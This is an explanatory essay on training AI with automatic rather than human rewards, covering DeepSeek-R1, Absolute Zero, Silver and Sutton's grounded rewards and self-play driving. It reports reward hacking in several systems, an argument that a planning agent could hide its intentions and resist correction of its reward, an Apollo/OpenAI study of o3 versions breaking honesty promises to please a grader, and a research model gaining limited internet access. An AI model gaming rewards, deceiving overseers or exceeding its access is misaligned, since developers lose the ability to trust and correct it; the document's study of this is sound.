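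According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the turning point for language models, describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first, R1-Zero, started from a language model that had learned only to continue text, and it was given no worked examples of reasoning. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and simple rules checked whether each final answer was right and in the required format.

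The update compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

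During training, R1-Zero's first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had rewarded it for any of these changes.

The run produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. It took 198 hours on 512 graphics processors and averaged about 7.5 answers a second, close to the eight games a second of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. DeepSeek puts the computing cost at $202,000. At two minutes and $1.30 per answer, human raters would have needed 177,000 hours and cost $6.9 million, and two minutes is too short to check a competition-maths solution.

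DeepSeek says it did not use a learned reward model for reasoning because its researchers had found that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the system. As an example of reward hacking, it describes a run with a reward model for helpfulness in which the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contests.

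Automatic checks can be unreliable or slow. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them. Running tests on code takes time, so the system did it while the model was writing other answers. For software engineering tasks, the tests were so slow that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. An hour-long check delays training much as a human judge would, although a company can buy more machines to run it.

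The "Zero" in R1-Zero's name is also slightly misleading. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, R1-Zero started from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including a good deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek credits this earlier training with giving the model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

### Preferences in the last 400 steps

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese and English, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore used human annotators in training its second model, R1. The annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. R1 learned to imitate these examples before its reinforcement learning began.

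The table follows R1 through its training. An AI judge scored ArenaHard, which is meant to reflect users' preferences.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| After imitating readable reasoning | 59.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| After imitating 800,000 varied examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
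| After reinforcement learning on mixed rewards | 79.8% | 83.3% | 92.3% |

Training the model to imitate readable reasoning initially lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training on automatic checks recovered most of the loss but barely improved instruction-following. The model's ArenaHard score rose by almost 17 points in the last stage, when DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

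That stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of people to judge the 66,000 pairs of answers used for the helpfulness reward. The model judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept only clear results and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers.

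DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward slightly lowered coding results, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read. Liu and Wang made a similar choice when they added a bonus for winning at Go by a larger margin.

For tasks such as writing, where no reliable check exists, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. It calls scaling beyond that an open challenge. Rubrics turn part of such a task into a checklist, but a model still has to judge each item.

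### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero needed no human judges, but it still needed problems with answers, and people had written most of those for exams and competitions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both invent the problems, as the proposer, and attempt them, as the solver.

Each task involves a short program, an input and the program's output. The solver gets part of this and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. When the task is to predict the output, the proposer writes only the program and the input. The researchers' system then runs the program in Python to get the correct answer, so the proposer doesn't have to supply it.

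The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate over several attempts, s:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver gets a task right in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. The reward is 0.25 for six successes and zero for none or eight. The proposer therefore gets the highest reward for tasks the solver rarely solves, and it has to find harder ones as the solver improves. Self-play in Go raises the difficulty in the same way, because the opponent is a copy of the learner.

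Training on these tasks raised the average maths score of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although every task was about code. Specialist code models trained with ordinary verifiable rewards had gained only 0.65 points in maths. Larger models benefited more, with the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions gaining 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on the overall average. Zhao and colleagues' best model beat earlier models by an average of 1.8 points across maths and coding, although some of the earlier models had trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected.

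"Zero data" again refers only to the last part of training, since the starting models had learned from human text and code. The researchers also chose the three kinds of task and wrote the proposer's reward. Python can mark any question whose answer is the output of a program. This covers a lot of reasoning, but Python can't judge whether a summary is fair or an apology is sincere. Without people in the loop, nobody reads the model's output during training. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend more work on safety.

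### Silver and Sutton's case against human judgement

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think AI training should rely much less on human judges. They object that in RLHF, people judge an action before anyone knows its results. An expert who reads a health assistant's advice rewards what sounds right, whether or not it makes the patient healthier. If the expert prefers one sleep plan but another works better, the assistant learns to recommend the worse one. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and argue that it puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent, which can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate.

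They would instead use *grounded rewards*, which measure what happened. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a tutor from exam results, and a materials scientist's assistant from the measured strength of a material. People can still supply such rewards by reporting on their own experience. Someone who has eaten a cake can say how it tasted, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

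Human feedback does limit what agents can learn, but less than some of their wording implies. At one point they write that agents trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", but people can reward improvements they couldn't produce themselves, as they did when Christiano and colleagues trained a robot to do a backflip.

Grounded rewards can also measure the wrong thing. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of possible signals, and a chatbot that Han and colleagues trained at Meta on users' hearts learned to say goodbye too often. The policy exploited the hearts even though they were reactions to real conversations rather than an expert's prejudgement.

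Grounded rewards would not always make training faster, either. If a sleep plan takes a month to show results, each trial takes a month, however many chips the company owns. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials can't finish overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. Removing the human judge restores the speed of self-play only where a computer can both run the task and check the result.

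### Their concession, and two objections

Silver and Sutton accept that an assistant which maximised a single measurement would not do whatever its user wanted. They propose using a neural network as the reward function and letting users guide it. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, then adjust the combination according to the user's satisfaction. They write that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". A reward model trained on comparisons relies on the same idea, but theirs would also use measurements of the world.

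The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues against this plan. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force its user to exercise. Developers deal with such failures today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again, as Cursor did when Composer avoided difficult edits. The essay's author expects this to keep working for some time and then fail suddenly. An agent good enough at planning would foresee that its developers might change it, and would hide its intentions until they no longer could change it.

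The essay also argues that an agent that plans ahead usually relies on its own learned estimate of what is valuable, not on the reward function, and the two can differ in situations the agent has never met. The essay compares such an agent to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to start wanting it. The agent could avoid a correction to its reward for the same reason.

This argument concerns future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, and no experiment has tested it at that level of ability. The author thinks today's language models are safer because most of their behaviour comes from imitating human text. That reassurance weakens as reinforcement learning makes up more of a model's training. Silver and Sutton concede that long-running autonomous agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that trial and error does not guarantee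 a well-aligned reward.

The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* makes a milder objection. It accepts that agents need signals from real outcomes but argues that people also learn a great deal by being told things. Song and colleagues' results support this, since their models learned much more from written critiques than from scores.

### Models that aim to please the grader

Even an error-free check doesn't determine what a model learns to aim for. One model might solve a problem because the user wants it solved, and another because the grader will reward it. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, the two models behave identically, so they earn the same reward.

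*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

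| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

What the model believed about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it thought would be rewarded. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on style, such as the choice of quotation mark. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and developers, behaviour changed comparatively little over the training run.

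The researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may suspect it is being tested. In one of their examples, a model chose the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the versions had not gone through the safety training that a released model gets. The study also didn't include a run with human raters, so it can't show that automatic checks make models focus on their grader more than people's judgements would. Wen and colleagues' models learned to win over human raters too. The study is still good evidence that the incentive to please the judge remains when a program replaces the human.

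Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards helps in many different tasks. If they are right, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal, adding more varied tasks, may not work. A model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will do well on all of them, so the problem won't show up in the reward and somebody has to look for it with separate tests like these.

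### Self-play driving with no human data

Driving is a useful test of how well self-play works outside games. A simulator can detect a crash as easily as a program can score a game of Go, but a car also has to share the road with people, who may not drive like the simulated cars it trained with.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy at Apple without any recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, all controlled by the same network. In under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, the policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of continuous driving. The researchers estimate that training cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the run.

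The policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of them based on recordings of real traffic. On one of those, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed the collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In Gigaflow's own simulated traffic, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since applied self-play to policies that drive from camera images, and also reports that more simulated experience keeps improving the result.

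People contributed to Gigaflow through its reward, which increases for reaching the destination and staying centred in the lane, and decreases for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic. According to a later paper, it has nine terms that somebody had to tune, and such tuning is laborious and error-prone.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) shows how self-play can go wrong. The researchers applied Gigaflow's ideas to a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy their policy. Their cars got through junctions without colliding and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. They also scored below Gigaflow on the benchmarks.

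A policy trained only with copies of itself can easily make the mistake of relying on others to act as it does. When two cars meet head-on in a narrow street, they pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. Self-play can settle on either convention, because the reward is the same. But a car trained to swerve left will crash into a human driver who swerves right. A Go program doesn't have this problem, because it never has to coordinate with its opponent. *SPACeR* (2025) lists this divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

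### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving it takes to correct this. They kept the reward as simple as possible, with 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. First they trained a small policy, τ, to imitate recorded drivers. Then they trained the main policy, π, through self-play, with a penalty for driving differently from τ:

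$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]$$

Here, o is what the car can observe and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitation policy brakes 90% of the time when approaching a junction. The KL divergence is about 1.76 if the self-play policy brakes 10% of the time, but only 0.04 if it brakes 80% of the time. RLHF uses a similar penalty to keep a language model close to its starting point.

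Every version trained on 20 billion simulated steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers then tested each policy in 10,000 recorded scenes in which everyone else moved as they had in real life:

| Human driving used | All collisions | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
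| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, with no self-play | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data, about 200 clips of nine seconds each, to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. More data made little further difference. The last row of the table shows a leading imitation method trained on the entire dataset, which did worse than self-play with 30 minutes of human data. The remaining crashes were also milder with human data. Without it, 23% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for a policy trained with it.

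The unassisted policy drove too hastily, finishing a scene in 38 steps on average, while the policies that used human data took 64. The policies with human data also kept a greater distance from other cars and gave way at junctions, without any term in the simple reward or hand-written rule for doing so.

Cars trained with human data left the road about twice as often as those trained without it, a drawback that the paper gives less attention than the improvement. Ten minutes of human data was too little and raised the total number of collisions. Besides the 30 minutes of demonstrations, the same dataset of real traffic supplied the simulator's roads, starting positions and destinations.

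Replayed drivers can't react to the car, so the results are weak evidence of how people would respond to it. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate was 2.1–2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues tested only in simulation and did not establish how well the results would carry over to real roads.

*TerraZero* (2026) criticises an earlier method of this kind for tying the policy to recorded human behaviour, which stops self-play from exploring freely beyond it. That would be a serious drawback if the aim were to find the best possible way to drive. However, Cornelisse and colleagues' policies drove much better than the imitation policies they were penalised for departing from, so the penalty did not strictly limit them to that level. The penalty also rules out some unusual strategies that other drivers on a public road couldn't cope with.

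Nobody judged the cars' behaviour during these runs, so the human contribution took no training time. The runs used about two years of simulated driving for each minute of recorded driving.

### Writing the checks and stopping the run

Even when automatic checks score the answers, people still decide what those checks should reward. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that don't publish their tests. A language model wrote candidate tests, and DeepSeek used existing correct solutions to throw out the faulty ones. From the rest, it kept the tests that caught mistakes in incorrect solutions. A gap in a problem's tests affects every answer the policy writes to that problem, so an hour spent on a check can be far more useful than an hour spent on a single answer.

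People also have to be able to stop a run. When Ziegler and colleagues' model learned overnight to write obscene text, the only damage was one failed experiment, but an agent that can use a computer could do more harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause of some of the company's reinforcement learning in August.
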